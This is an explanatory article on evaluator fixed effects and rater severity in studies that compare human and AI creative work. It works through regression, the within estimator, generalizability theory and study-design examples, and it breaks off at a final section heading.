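# Evaluator fixed effects in human ratings of AI and human work

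## What is an evaluator fixed effect?

An evaluator fixed effect is a separate constant that a statistical model estimates for each person who scores a set of works. It lets researchers compare works within one person's scores instead of across different people's scores. This matters in studies that use people's scores to measure whether humans or AI systems produce better stories, drawings, product ideas or summaries, and by how much, because each score depends partly on the work and partly on who scored it.

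Suppose two people score the same story out of ten, and one gives it a 4 and the other a 7. Since they read the same story, the three-point difference must come from the readers. The first reader may be harsh about everything, or she may just dislike this kind of story. If the harsh reader happened to get most of the stories written by a language model, and the generous reader got most of the human ones, the plain averages would make the model look worse than it is.

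An *evaluator* is a person or language model that scores work, also called a rater, judge, reviewer or annotator. An *output* is one scored piece of work. An *agent* is a source of outputs that a study compares with other sources, and the same AI model under two different prompts can count as two agents. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, had three agents and 400 outputs: 200 ideas from humans, 100 from the language model GPT-4 prompted without examples, and 100 from GPT-4 prompted with examples.

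### The parts of a score

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat the labeling of data as a kind of measurement. In their model, the label a person assigns equals the item's true value plus error from the item's own ambiguity, error from the person's stable tendencies, and error from passing circumstances such as fatigue. A comparison of agents needs a slightly different split, because the quantity of interest belongs to the agent and not to the single item:

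score = agent quality + the output's own deviation − evaluator severity + noise

or, in symbols,

$$Y_{ij} = q_{a(j)} + d_j - s_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *i* is the evaluator, *j* is the output and *a(j)* is the agent that produced it. *q* is the average quality of that agent's work, and *d* is how far this output lies above or below that average. *Severity*, *s*, is the evaluator's constant tendency to score lower than others do, so it is subtracted; a lenient evaluator has a negative *s*. The noise term *e* covers everything else. If the story above came from an agent of average quality 6 and was half a point better than that agent's average, an evaluator with severity 2 and a noise term of −0.5 would give it 6 + 0.5 − 2 − 0.5 = 4. An evaluator with severity −1 and the same noise would give it 7.

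Severity has no natural zero. If every agent's quality and every evaluator's severity rise by one point, the equation predicts the same scores, so no set of scores can distinguish a harsh panel from a poor batch of work. Only differences between evaluators and differences between agents are meaningful here. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, checked this on twelve language models that scored 977 Portuguese-language school essays, measuring each model's severity against human scores and then against the models' own average. Both methods gave the same order of models and the same gap between the harshest and most lenient, 219 points on a scale of 1000.

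### Regression in plain words

Researchers usually estimate the gap between AI and human scores with a regression. A regression chooses the unknown numbers in an equation so that its predictions are as close as possible to the observed scores. The ordinary version does this by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. To compare AI with humans, the researcher adds a *dummy variable*, a column that is 1 when an AI model made the output and 0 when a human did. The equation multiplies this column by a number called its *coefficient*. If the equation contains only this column and a constant, the coefficient is the average AI score minus the average human score.

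A *standard error* measures how much a coefficient would typically differ from its true value by chance if someone repeated the study with new data. The usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. In the product-idea study, the coefficient for GPT-4 without examples was 0.059, with an interval from 0.030 to 0.088, so the standard error was about 0.015. The estimate is about four times its standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce.

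A *control variable* is a further column that the researcher adds so that the coefficient of interest compares like with like. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes a coefficient in such an equation as the "impact" of one variable after adjusting for the others, and its quotation marks around "impact" are deserved, since the algebra alone does not establish a cause. Evaluator fixed effects are control variables of a simple kind: one dummy variable per evaluator, equal to 1 for that evaluator's scores and 0 for everyone else's. The equation becomes

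$$Y_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta D_j + \text{error}$$

where *D* is the AI dummy, β is the gap between agents and α is the evaluator's own constant. Severity ends up in α. The output's own deviation stays in the error.

### Subtracting each evaluator's mean

A study with 300 evaluators would need 300 extra columns. There is a shortcut, and it also shows what the columns do. Average the last equation over all the scores that evaluator *i* gave, then subtract that average from each score:

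$$Y_{ij} - \bar{Y}_i = \beta (D_j - \bar{D}_i) + \text{error}$$

The constant α drops out because a constant minus its own average is zero. The regression now relates each score's distance from that evaluator's mean score to the AI dummy's distance from its own mean for that evaluator. The dummy's mean is the share of AI outputs among the works the evaluator scored. Economists call the resulting estimate of β the *within estimator*.

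The shortcut gives exactly the same β as the 300 columns because of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. By this theorem, a researcher can get a coefficient from a long regression in two steps. The first is to remove whatever the controls predict from both the outcome and the variable of interest, and the second is to regress what remains of the outcome on what remains of the variable. NYU Stern's *An efficient way with one-way fixed effects* explains that when the controls are group dummies, the first step is just subtracting group means. The theorem is algebraic, so it holds however the scores arose.

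Four scores are enough to work through an example by hand. Evaluator 1 gives agent A a 4 and agent B a 5. Evaluator 2 gives A a 1 and B a 2.

| Evaluator | Agent | Score | Evaluator's mean | Score minus mean | B dummy minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | B | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The two evaluators' levels differ by 3 points, but their rows are identical after the subtraction. β is the sum of the row-by-row products of the last two columns (4 × 0.25 = 1) divided by the sum of the squares of the last column (also 1). This gives a gap of 1 point in favor of B, the same as in each evaluator's own scores.

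Plain averages would have given the same answer here, 3.5 against 2.5, because each evaluator scored both agents. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of team creativity, relies on the same design. Every evaluator scored every submission, so differences in severity cancel out of the team averages. If we delete two of the four scores, so that evaluator 1 sees only A and evaluator 2 sees only B, the raw gap becomes 2 − 4 = −2, which has the wrong sign. The within estimator can't recover the gap either, because both dummies minus their means are zero and the estimator would have to divide by zero.

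The within estimator is a weighted average of each evaluator's gap between AI and human scores. An evaluator who scores *n* outputs, a share *p* of them by AI, gets the weight *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*). Someone who scores five AI outputs and five human ones gets a weight of 2.5. The weight falls to 0.9 for nine AI outputs and one human one, and to zero for ten AI outputs and no human ones.

If a researcher subtracts the evaluator means and then runs an ordinary regression, the conventional standard error is too small because the software doesn't account for the means having been estimated from the same data. *The Frisch--Waugh--Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) gives the exact correction. For 50 evaluators with four scores each, the correct standard error is about 16% larger than the uncorrected one. Regression routines built for fixed effects make this correction automatically.

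### What the constants absorb

Subtracting each evaluator's mean removes anything that stays the same across all of that evaluator's scores. For example, a 40-year-old evaluator is 40 for every output, so age minus its mean is zero in every row. Expertise, native language and general temperament drop out for the same reason. The textbook chapter *Panel Data Models* warns against including such traits in a fixed effects regression because they are collinear with the constants, meaning that the dummies already reproduce them exactly.

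So a regression with evaluator fixed effects cannot show whether experts score lower than novices. It can still show whether the gap between AI and human work is larger among experts, because the product of the expertise and AI-authorship variables changes from one output to the next. The fixed effects also control for unmeasured traits that shift all of an evaluator's scores equally. For example, if grumpiness lowers all of a person's scores by the same amount, that evaluator's constant absorbs the difference, and the researcher doesn't need to measure grumpiness.

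### What the constants leave in

"By the same amount" is a strong condition, and severity is the only common evaluator habit that meets it.

An evaluator fixed effect does not correct for differences in *scale use*. Suppose two evaluators see the same difference in quality between a weak story and a strong one. The first scores them 2 and 6, while the second, who avoids extremes, scores them 3 and 5. Both evaluators have a mean of 4, so subtracting it still leaves a gap of 4 points between the first evaluator's scores and 2 between the second's. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, call a preference for the middle of the scale centrality and a preference for its ends extremity. Among fifteen evaluators who scored news summaries by people and by language models from 1 to 7, they found one whose scores bunched in the middle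 far more than anyone else's. Correcting for differences in scale use takes a model with more than one number per evaluator.

*Halo* is the spread of a general impression into scores that should be separate. An evaluator who likes a story's prose may also rate its originality and plot higher. An evaluator fixed effect doesn't remove this bias, because the bias varies from story to story and the fixed effect is constant across an evaluator's ratings. If AI text tends to be fluent and fluency produces a halo, part of a measured gap in originality could really be a gap in fluency, even with evaluator fixed effects included.

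Evaluators also change over time, which is called *drift*. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score two batches of research ideas, typically about three weeks apart, with the same human-written idea in both. The average score for that idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, an amount that chance could explain. Individual evaluators' scores changed much more than the average. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between the things scored, was only 0.59 between the two rounds. Some of the individual change is noise and some may be a lasting change in standards, but two rounds cannot fully separate them. A fixed effect removes an evaluator's average level over the whole study, so if an evaluator grows stricter during a session and the AI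 outputs come late, the added strictness still lowers the AI's scores.

When language models are used as evaluators, their severity can change from one version to the next. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift in severity every time, of up to 133 points out of 1000. If a provider updates the model halfway through a study, the evaluator has in effect changed, and researchers should give each version its own constant.

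The remaining habit is a *taste for certain agents*, where an evaluator marks AI work in particular up or down. Statisticians call this an evaluator-by-agent interaction. It is easy to confuse with severity. The constant removes a point that a severe evaluator takes off everything, but a point taken off AI work alone changes the gap itself and becomes part of β. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish come close to confusing the two when they illustrate severity with evaluators who are harsher on machine-generated outputs. In their summary data, the same evaluator's estimated severity varied from one system to the next, but part of that variation is probably noise, because they fitted each system separately and some of the estimates rest on few ratings.

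### Where the idea comes from

In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), the economist Edgeworth compared the marks that two examiners gave the same 400 English compositions. The average mark was 227, and the typical discrepancy between the examiners (the root of the mean squared difference) was 67. Part of this discrepancy came from a constant difference of about 20 marks between the two men, which Edgeworth compared to a "personal equation", the astronomers' name for an observer's habitual error. When he subtracted the square of 20 from the square of 67, the discrepancy fell to 64. The constant difference accounted for less than a tenth of the squared disagreement, and the rest varied from essay to essay.

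Edgeworth thought the constant perhaps should not count at all, since it shifts every candidate's mark equally and leaves their order unchanged. This is true when both examiners mark every candidate. But the London Matriculation Examination divided the papers among examiners, and *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter on the work of Francis Galton, reports that a candidate's chance of passing depended largely on which examiner marked the paper. The personal equation was much larger in history, languages and literature than in the sciences.

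Psychologists supplied most of the vocabulary. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace "halo" to Thorndike in 1920, "lenient" to Kneeland in 1929 and "severe" to Ford in 1931. Ford also proposed a way to remove both leniency and severity from the scores. By the late 1970s, researchers used these terms without agreeing on how to measure them. Some diagnosed leniency when the average score was above the middle of the scale, others when evaluators' averages differed from one another. If half of a panel is harsh and half is generous, the average score can still fall in the middle of the scale, so only the second method would detect the difference between evaluators. Evaluator fixed effects correspond to this second method, which psychologists know as the rater main effect in an analysis of variance.

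Economists arrived at the same arithmetic by studying farms. In 1961, Yair Mundlak wanted to explain differences in agricultural productivity, and he suspected that good managers both used more inputs and got more out of them. Nobody could measure management, so he gave each farmer a dummy variable. Bellemare and Millimet (2025), in *Retrospectives*, describe how his estimator became the default in applied economics. The same method, with the same weakness, applies to ratings when evaluators replace farmers, outputs replace seasons and severity replaces management. Mundlak assumed only that management stays constant over a few years, and Millimet and Bellemare (2025), in *On the (Mis) Use of the Fixed Effects Estimator*, show that the estimator can become badly biased as a study runs longer and the supposed constants change.

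The term "fixed effects" has different meanings in economics and psychology. To an economist, a regression "with fixed effects" has a separate constant for every unit. In the mixed models common in psychology, "fixed effects" are the ordinary coefficients, such as the gap between agents. Evaluators usually enter these models as random effects, which are draws from a distribution whose spread the model estimates. The product-idea study reports "two fixed-effects", but both are for the source of the idea, not for evaluators.

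## How much do evaluators differ when they score creative and AI work?

In some studies of creative work, evaluators differ in severity by more than the works differ in quality, and in others they hardly differ at all. Researchers usually measure this with *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It treats the evaluators in a study as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source.

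The simplest case is a *fully crossed design*, in which every evaluator scores every output. Each score is then an overall mean, plus the output's quality relative to that mean, minus the evaluator's severity, plus a remainder:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + o_j - s_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *o* combines the agent's quality and the output's own deviation, which were separate terms in the earlier equation. The remainder *e* contains both noise and the *interaction* between evaluator and output, such as one reader's dislike of a particular story. No calculation can separate noise from interaction when evaluators score each output only once.

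Suppose two evaluators score four stories out of ten.

| Story | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| R | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| S | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Mean | 5 | 7 | 6 |

If only quality and severity affected the scores, evaluator 2 would be two points above evaluator 1 on every story. The actual gaps are 3, 1, 2 and 2 points, so each score for P and Q has a remainder of plus or minus half a point. The squared remainders add up to 1, and dividing by the table's 3 degrees of freedom gives a variance of 0.33.

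The four story means have a variance of 3.83. Each mean averages two scores, so it contains half of the remainder variance of 0.33. Subtracting that half leaves 3.67 for real differences between stories. The evaluators' means, 5 and 7, have a variance of 2. Each averages four scores, so we subtract a quarter of the remainder variance, which leaves 1.92 for differences in severity.

| Source | Variance | Share |
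|---|---|---|
| Differences between stories | 3.67 | 62% |
| Severity | 1.92 | 32% |
| Interaction and noise | 0.33 | 6% |

### Same order, different level

These two evaluators rank the stories identically, yet they differ by two points on average. Whether they "agree" depends on whether severity counts as error, and there are two intraclass correlations to match. The *consistency* version leaves severity out:

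$$\text{ICC}_C = \frac{\sigma^2_o}{\sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_e} = \frac{3.67}{4.00} = 0.92$$

The *absolute-agreement* version includes it:

$$\text{ICC}_A = \frac{\sigma^2_o}{\sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_e} = \frac{3.67}{5.92} = 0.62$$

In generalizability theory, the same pair are called the generalizability coefficient and the dependability coefficient. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, advise most psychologists to look at the generalizability coefficient, because their studies compare participants with one another rather than with a pass mark. That advice is sound when every evaluator scores everything. If different evaluators score different outputs, differences in their severity affect the comparison, and the generalizability coefficient overstates how reliable the scores are.

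### The reliability of an average

Averaging over *k* evaluators divides the error variance by *k* and leaves the differences between outputs alone. If one evaluator's scores have reliability ρ, the reliability of the mean is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives it for test items, and it works the same way for evaluators. It holds for either intraclass correlation, but for absolute agreement it assumes that either the same *k* people score every output or each output gets *k* people drawn at random.

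The formula matters a lot for the *consensual assessment technique*, the standard way of scoring creativity in psychology since Teresa Amabile introduced it in 1982. Experts in a field independently score a set of works by their own sense of what is creative, without a rubric. Panels of ten or more are common, and their reliabilities typically exceed 0.70 and often reach the 0.90s.

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had 10 published poets and 106 students score 205 very short science-fiction poems from 1 to 6. They measured reliability with coefficient alpha, which equals the consistency intraclass correlation for a panel's average. Alpha was 0.83 for the poets and 0.94 for the students, so the students look more reliable. But there were ten times as many of them. Running the formula backwards gives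 a reliability of about 0.33 for a single poet and 0.12 for a single student. Ten students would then reach

$$\frac{10 \times 0.12}{1 + 9 \times 0.12} = 0.58$$

which matches the 0.575 that Kaufman and colleagues calculated.

### How much of the variance is severity?

Cronbach's alpha isn't affected by how harsh or generous each rater is overall, so the high alphas reported for creativity panels over decades don't show how much individual experts differed in severity. We need studies that published the full variance decomposition to measure that.

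Hass and colleagues paid three people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to score the ideas of 80 participants from 1 to 5. For two prompts, participants suggested unusual uses for an object (a brick, a knife), and for two others they suggested consequences of an imaginary event, such as people no longer needing sleep. In *Examining the assessment of creativity with generalizability theory* (van Hooijdonk, Mainhard and colleagues, 2022), two evaluators used a modified consensual assessment technique to score 137 primary school pupils' solutions to two everyday problems. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* analyzes a performance assessment outside creativity research. In all three, the person being measured takes the place of the agent.

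| Study | Person | Severity | Person-by-evaluator | Tasks and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hass and colleagues, uses | 24% | 27% | 1% | 48% |
| Hass and colleagues, consequences | 11% | 57% | 3% | 30% |
| Van Hooijdonk and colleagues, originality | 22% | 15% | 1% | 62% |
| Van Hooijdonk and colleagues, completeness | 22% | 6% | 0% | 72% |
| Van Hooijdonk and colleagues, practicality | 28% | 2% | 0% | 70% |
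| Brennan | 29% | 0.3% | 0% | 71% |

On the consequences prompts, the standard deviation of evaluators' severity was 0.59 points, compared with 0.26 for real differences between the people they scored. With three evaluators and two prompts, the generalizability coefficient was 0.52 and the dependability coefficient was 0.27.

Severity's share of the variance was as high as 57% partly because the researchers averaged each evaluator's scores for a person over about six ideas, which removes much of the noise but none of the severity. Three other evaluators gave one score to each person's whole set of ideas. Their severities were about as far apart in points, but severity made up only 19% of the variance for uses and 12% for consequences, because the scores were much noisier. Severity's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how many points it could add to a gap between agents, and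 its standard deviation is more useful.

These estimates are also rough, since each rests on only two or three evaluators. For example, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) used simulated scores from three language models and estimated a severity variance of 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

In the Dutch data, one of the two evaluators gave originality scores about twice as high as the other's on both problems, while their practicality scores were close. This makes sense because people can check whether a plan for keeping ice cream cold would work, but their judgment of originality depends on what they have seen before. *Rater effects in creativity assessment* (Long and Pang, 2015) used a much larger panel of 45 evaluators in three groups, who gave 2,160 scores. Dependability was low in every group. Through interviews, Long and Pang traced this to differences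 in how the evaluators approached scoring, how they used the scale and what they thought creativity was.

The evaluators differed in severity, but the person-by-evaluator column shows that each was about equally severe with everyone, as evaluator fixed effects require. *Decomposing the True Score Variance in Rated Responses to Divergent Thinking-Tasks* also found little interaction between person and evaluator. But all the work in these studies was by humans. An evaluator who is equally severe with 137 pupils may still be more or less severe with a language model, and these studies didn't test that.

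### Scores of AI work

Studies of AI work often publish a single agreement coefficient, and it takes some care to see what went into it.

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, collected 65 stories about a fight between the hero of a comic novel and a pterodactyl, five by humans and five by each of twelve language models. Ten creative writing students with experience as assessors scored them on ten criteria. Each scored 13 stories, one from every agent, and every story got two evaluators. Agreement, measured by linearly weighted *kappa*, was 0.48, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.54. This version of kappa compares the average gap between two evaluators' scores with the gap that random pairing would produce:

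$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average observed gap}}{\text{average gap expected by chance}}$$

On average, the evaluators' scores were about half as far apart as they would be by chance. Total scores for the same story correlated at 0.58. Differences in severity don't affect the correlation between two fixed evaluators, but this correlation pools five pairs, so differences in severity between the pairs probably lowered it.

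The wide range in quality among the agents also raised agreement. Their average scores ranged from 32 to 80 out of 100, and it was easy to see that the weakest models wrote worse stories than GPT-4. All of these coefficients rise when the outputs differ more in quality, even if the evaluators are no more careful. If a study compared only agents of similar quality, the same ten evaluators would probably have a lower kappa.

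Agreement was weaker in *CLIN* (2026), where five evaluators scored short Persian literary texts by people and by language models. The absolute-agreement coefficient for the average of all five evaluators was 0.40 for originality, 0.49 for creativity and 0.56 for elaboration. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one evaluator's originality scores would have a reliability of about 0.12, the same as a student's in the poetry study. Reaching 0.80 would take about 31 such evaluators.

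At the other extreme, *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.68 to 0.79 between human evaluators of creative uses for objects, and 0.41 to 0.57 between a language model and the human average. The values of 0.12 and 0.79 differ partly because the material differs, and a use for a brick is easier to judge than a piece of literature. They also differ because *Breaking Homogeneity* used the consistency version of the coefficient for its model, which is not lowered when some evaluators score more severely than others.

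In *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026) added ChatGPT to a panel of four human evaluators. ChatGPT gave systematically higher scores than the humans, but the panel remained internally consistent. Agreement was strongest for drawings and weakest for verbal tasks.

### The same evaluator, twice

An evaluator has to score the same output more than once before noise can be separated from their lasting opinion of it. Zhang and colleagues had 63 researchers each score one human-written control idea in both rounds. The idea came from a recent paper in the researcher's own field and appeared each time among six AI-generated ideas. None of the researchers knew that they would see it again. They scored every idea on eight dimensions and on overall quality, for a total of 7,938 scores.

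The intraclass correlation between the two rounds was 0.59, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.76. It measures absolute agreement between rounds, so someone who gives the same harsh scores both times counts as perfectly reliable. The other 41% of the variance comes only from changes within a person, and two different evaluators would presumably agree less. A single score had a typical error of about 1.6 points on the scale from 0 to 10. The researchers calculated that an individual's score has to change by about 4.4 points before we can be confident that the person's opinion changed. Consistency also varied by dimension, with a weighted kappa of 0.60 for originality and 0.28 for clarity.

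The evidence that evaluators as a group became more lenient is much weaker. The control idea's average score rose by 0.44 points, but the interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so chance could explain the rise. When 24 other researchers scored the same seven ideas in both rounds, their average rose by only 0.13 points, which chance could also explain.

Zhang and colleagues tuned their system between rounds to pick the AI ideas that first-round evaluators would like, and the new selection scored 0.29 points higher. When they subtracted each person's change in score on the control idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16. They conclude that the improvement was transient. However, the interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the original 0.29. Each person had only one control idea, so the correction added too much noise to distinguish a real gain from no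 gain.

### What high reliability does not guarantee

Average scores can be reliable without measuring what they are meant to measure. In the poetry study, the students' mean scores had a reliability of 0.94 but a correlation of only 0.22 with the poets' scores. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, found a correlation of 0.71 for short stories, so the mismatch depends on the kind of work.

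A bias that all evaluators share can raise reliability, because the formulas treat whatever evaluators agree on as a real difference between outputs. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated language models. Their combined scores had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the simulated human scores. Only a separate regression on length revealed the preference.

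Even reliable ratings can give a misleading comparison when different people score different agents, because one panel may be more severe than the other. If researchers assign evaluators to agents at random, adding more evaluators tends to reduce this difference. With a severity standard deviation of one point, the two panels' average severities will typically differ by about 0.2 points with 50 evaluators per agent and by about 0.1 points with 200.

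Adding evaluators doesn't correct for differences in leniency if evaluators aren't randomly assigned to works. In the study, the poets' scores averaged 3.09 and the students' averaged 4.47 for almost the same poems. If the poets had scored only human poems and the students only AI poems, AI would have appeared to win by about 1.4 points with no difference in quality. (The true gap in severity may be smaller, since one poem's student average appears as 6.88 on a scale that ended at 6.) Each panel's reliability would still look good, because researchers calculate it within a panel, where everyone shares the same leniency. Another hundred students would make the 4.47 more precise, but AI would still lead by about 1.4 points.

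## When do evaluator differences bias a comparison, and when do they only add noise?

Differences in severity bias a comparison when harsh evaluators score a larger share of one agent's work than of another's. If chance alone decides who scores what, the same differences only add noise. An estimate is *biased* if its average over many repetitions of the study would differ from the true gap between the agents. Noise makes individual estimates too high or too low, but these errors average out over repetitions. Collecting more scores in the same way reduces noise but not bias.

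### The size of the bias

An agent's average score contains the average severity of the people who scored it, and each evaluator counts in proportion to the number of scores they gave. Write $p_{iA}$ for the share of agent A's scores that came from evaluator *i*, and $p_{iB}$ for the share of B's. The raw gap is then

$$\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = (q_A - q_B) - \sum_i (p_{iA} - p_{iB})\, s_i + \text{noise}$$

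The middle term is the bias. For each evaluator, we take their share of A's scores minus their share of B's scores and multiply the difference by their severity. We then add these products across evaluators and subtract the total.

Suppose agent A's true quality is 3.0 and agent B's is 3.5. Lenient evaluators add a point to every score, and harsh ones subtract a point. Lenient evaluators gave 80% of A's scores but only 20% of B's, and harsh evaluators gave the rest. A's average is 3.0 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 3.6, and B's is 3.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 2.9. A appears to be 0.7 points better than B when it is actually 0.5 points worse, so the comparison is biased by 1.2 points.

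Evaluators can score unequal shares of A and B without biasing the comparison. If one lenient evaluator scores mostly A and an equally lenient one scores mostly B, their effects cancel. The comparison is biased only if evaluators' severity is related to which agent they score.

The formula also implies that the bias cannot exceed the fraction of A's scores that would have to come from different evaluators to match B's mix, multiplied by the gap between the harshest and the most lenient evaluator. In the example, this limit is 60% of 2 points, or 1.2 points, which equals the actual bias. If only 5% of the scores would have to come from different evaluators, the same evaluators could bias the comparison by at most 0.1 points.

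### When every evaluator scores everything

In a fully crossed design, each evaluator gives the same share of one agent's scores as of the other's, so the bias is zero however much the evaluators differ.

In the team-creativity study, *Too Late to Prune*, 148 three-person teams designed products. Some teams could use a language model for 15 minutes while searching for ideas, and others for 15 minutes later on, while choosing among them. Four experts scored every proposal without knowing which team had written it. The experts' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36 on a composite built mostly from ratings from 1 to 7, but these large differences cancel when the teams are compared, because all four experts scored every proposal.

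Teams with early access scored 0.361 points higher than teams with late access. The estimate is the same with or without evaluator fixed effects, even though the experts' average scores differed by more than six times that amount. If only the harshest expert had scored the early teams and only the most lenient had scored the late teams, the early teams would have looked almost two points worse.

The estimate ranges from 0.298 to 0.420, depending on which of the four experts the analysis leaves out. This variation comes from noise and from the experts' different opinions of particular submissions, not from differences in severity, which cancel for any three experts just as they do for all four.

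For evaluator differences to cancel, the scores must also be complete. If the harshest expert had skipped one submission, that submission's average would have risen by about 0.46 points, which is more than the effect of early access. A few missing scores make little difference if they are spread evenly across agents, but they matter if evaluators tend to give up on one kind of work, such as long AI outputs at the end of a session.

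### When chance decides who scores what

Few people will read 400 product ideas carefully, so researchers often give each evaluator a random selection. Each evaluator then contributes the same expected share of both agents' ratings, so the raw gap between the agents' mean ratings is right on average.

Even with random assignment, the shares will differ in any single study. The 80/20 split above produces the same 1.2-point error whether it arose by chance or was arranged. Random assignment only guarantees that the opposite split was equally likely beforehand. So it makes sense to check who scored what after a random draw, particularly with few evaluators.

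How much noise severity adds depends on how researchers hand out the work. Suppose severity has a variance of 1 across evaluators, and the residual, which here includes both noise and real differences between one agent's outputs, also has a variance of 1. Each agent gets 100 scores. If 200 people give one score each, every score carries both variances, and the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+1}{100} + \frac{1+1}{100}} = 0.20$$

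If the same 100 people each score one output from A and one from B, severity drops out of each person's difference:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}} = 0.14$$

Separate evaluators would need to give 200 scores per agent to be as precise. The table also shows two other ways of collecting the same 200 scores.

| Who scores what | Evaluators | Standard error, raw gap | Standard error, with fixed effects |
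|---|---|---|---|
| One output each | 200 | 0.20 | no estimate |
| Two outputs each, drawn at random | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One output from each agent | 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ten outputs each, all from one agent | 20 | 0.47 | no estimate |

Assigning outputs in random pairs works less well than might be expected, because about half of the evaluators get two outputs by the same agent. Their severity adds noise to the raw gap. With fixed effects, their scores drop out of the estimate, which then rests on the other 50 people. Giving every evaluator one output from each agent avoids both problems and requires no extra ratings.

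An ordinary regression that ignores who gave each score would report a standard error of about 0.20 for all four rows. This is too large when the same people score both agents, and adding evaluator fixed effects makes the reported standard error reflect the precision the design already had. It is far too small when 20 people each score ten outputs by one agent, because the regression treats ten scores from one harsh person as ten independent observations. In that case, a *clustered standard error*, which allows for scores from the same evaluator being alike, corrects the reported uncertainty but can't make the estimate more precise.

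Switching from separate evaluators to shared ones reduces the standard error more when severity accounts for more of the variance in scores. The switch multiplies the standard error by the square root of one minus severity's share of the variance. The standard error would fall by about a third if that share were 57%, as in the scores for imaginary consequences that Hass and colleagues collected, but would hardly change at Brennan's figure of 0.3%.

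### When some evaluators see more of one agent

Unequal assignment can arise unintentionally. A team may collect scores for human work first and hire new evaluators a year later, when it adds a newer AI model. On online platforms, people often choose their own tasks.

Evaluator fixed effects can remove the resulting bias. This is the earlier example, divided by type of evaluator:

| Evaluators | Agent A | Agent B | B minus A |
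|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Harsh | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| All scores together | 3.6 | 2.9 | −0.7 |

Both groups rate B half a point higher, so the within estimator, which averages these gaps, returns 0.5. The estimate is less precise when evaluators' ratings are split unevenly between the agents. If every evaluator had an 8-to-2 split, the standard error would be 25% larger than with even splits.

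The correction assumes that each evaluator gets a fair sample of each agent's work. Suppose an editor sends A's weakest stories to the most experienced readers, who are also the harshest, but hands out B's stories at random. The experienced readers then give A low scores both because they are harsh and because those stories are weak. The correction removes only the effect of their harshness, so A still looks worse than it is.

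It also assumes that a harsh evaluator is equally harsh on both agents, which is false if some evaluators are harsher or more lenient on AI work than on human work.

### When nothing links the evaluators

Suppose one panel scores only agent A and averages 4, while another scores only agent B and averages 3. A could be a point better, or the agents could be equal and the second panel a point harsher. Both explanations fit the scores equally well. In the regression, an agent's column equals the sum of the columns for the evaluators who scored it, so the model cannot separate the agent's effect from the evaluators' effects.

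Many programs respond by dropping a column and printing coefficients for the rest. If the dropped column is an evaluator's, the program still prints a coefficient for the agent, but that coefficient is just the difference between two evaluators' average ratings.

If such a study randomly assigned evaluators to panels, the panels have the same expected severity, and the plain difference in averages is an unbiased estimate with the larger standard error from the first row of the table. Without random assignment, researchers need outside evidence that the panels were equally severe.

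The choice of outputs can break a comparison in the same way. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a study of methods for mitigating demographic framing, one person scored a sample of outputs, but no two methods in the sample had worked on the same underlying item. According to the study, adding evaluators could not have fixed the comparison.

Evaluators don't all have to score the same agents, as long as the design is *connected*. In a graph with a point for every evaluator and every agent, and a line wherever an evaluator scored an agent, the design is connected if a path joins every pair of points. For example, say evaluator 1 gives agent A a 4 and agent C a 5, while evaluator 2 gives C a 3 and agent B a 2. Neither evaluator scored both A and B, but evaluator 1 puts A one point below C, and evaluator 2 puts B one point below C. A and B therefore tie after adjusting for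 the evaluators, although their raw scores are 4 and 2. This indirect comparison has twice the variance of a direct one because it combines the noise of two comparisons.

Rating the same output links two evaluators more strongly than rating different outputs by the same agent. If both evaluators read the same story by C, any difference in their scores comes from the evaluators. If they read different stories by C, their scores may differ because one story was better.

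The news-summary data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed are connected through such chains. Many summaries had only one evaluator, but 371 had at least two, and most evaluators scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. This was enough to estimate evaluators' severity separately for each system. A model that added the system as a further factor could not be estimated, so a connected design does not guarantee that the data can support every model.

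### An AI interviewer that seemed to stand still

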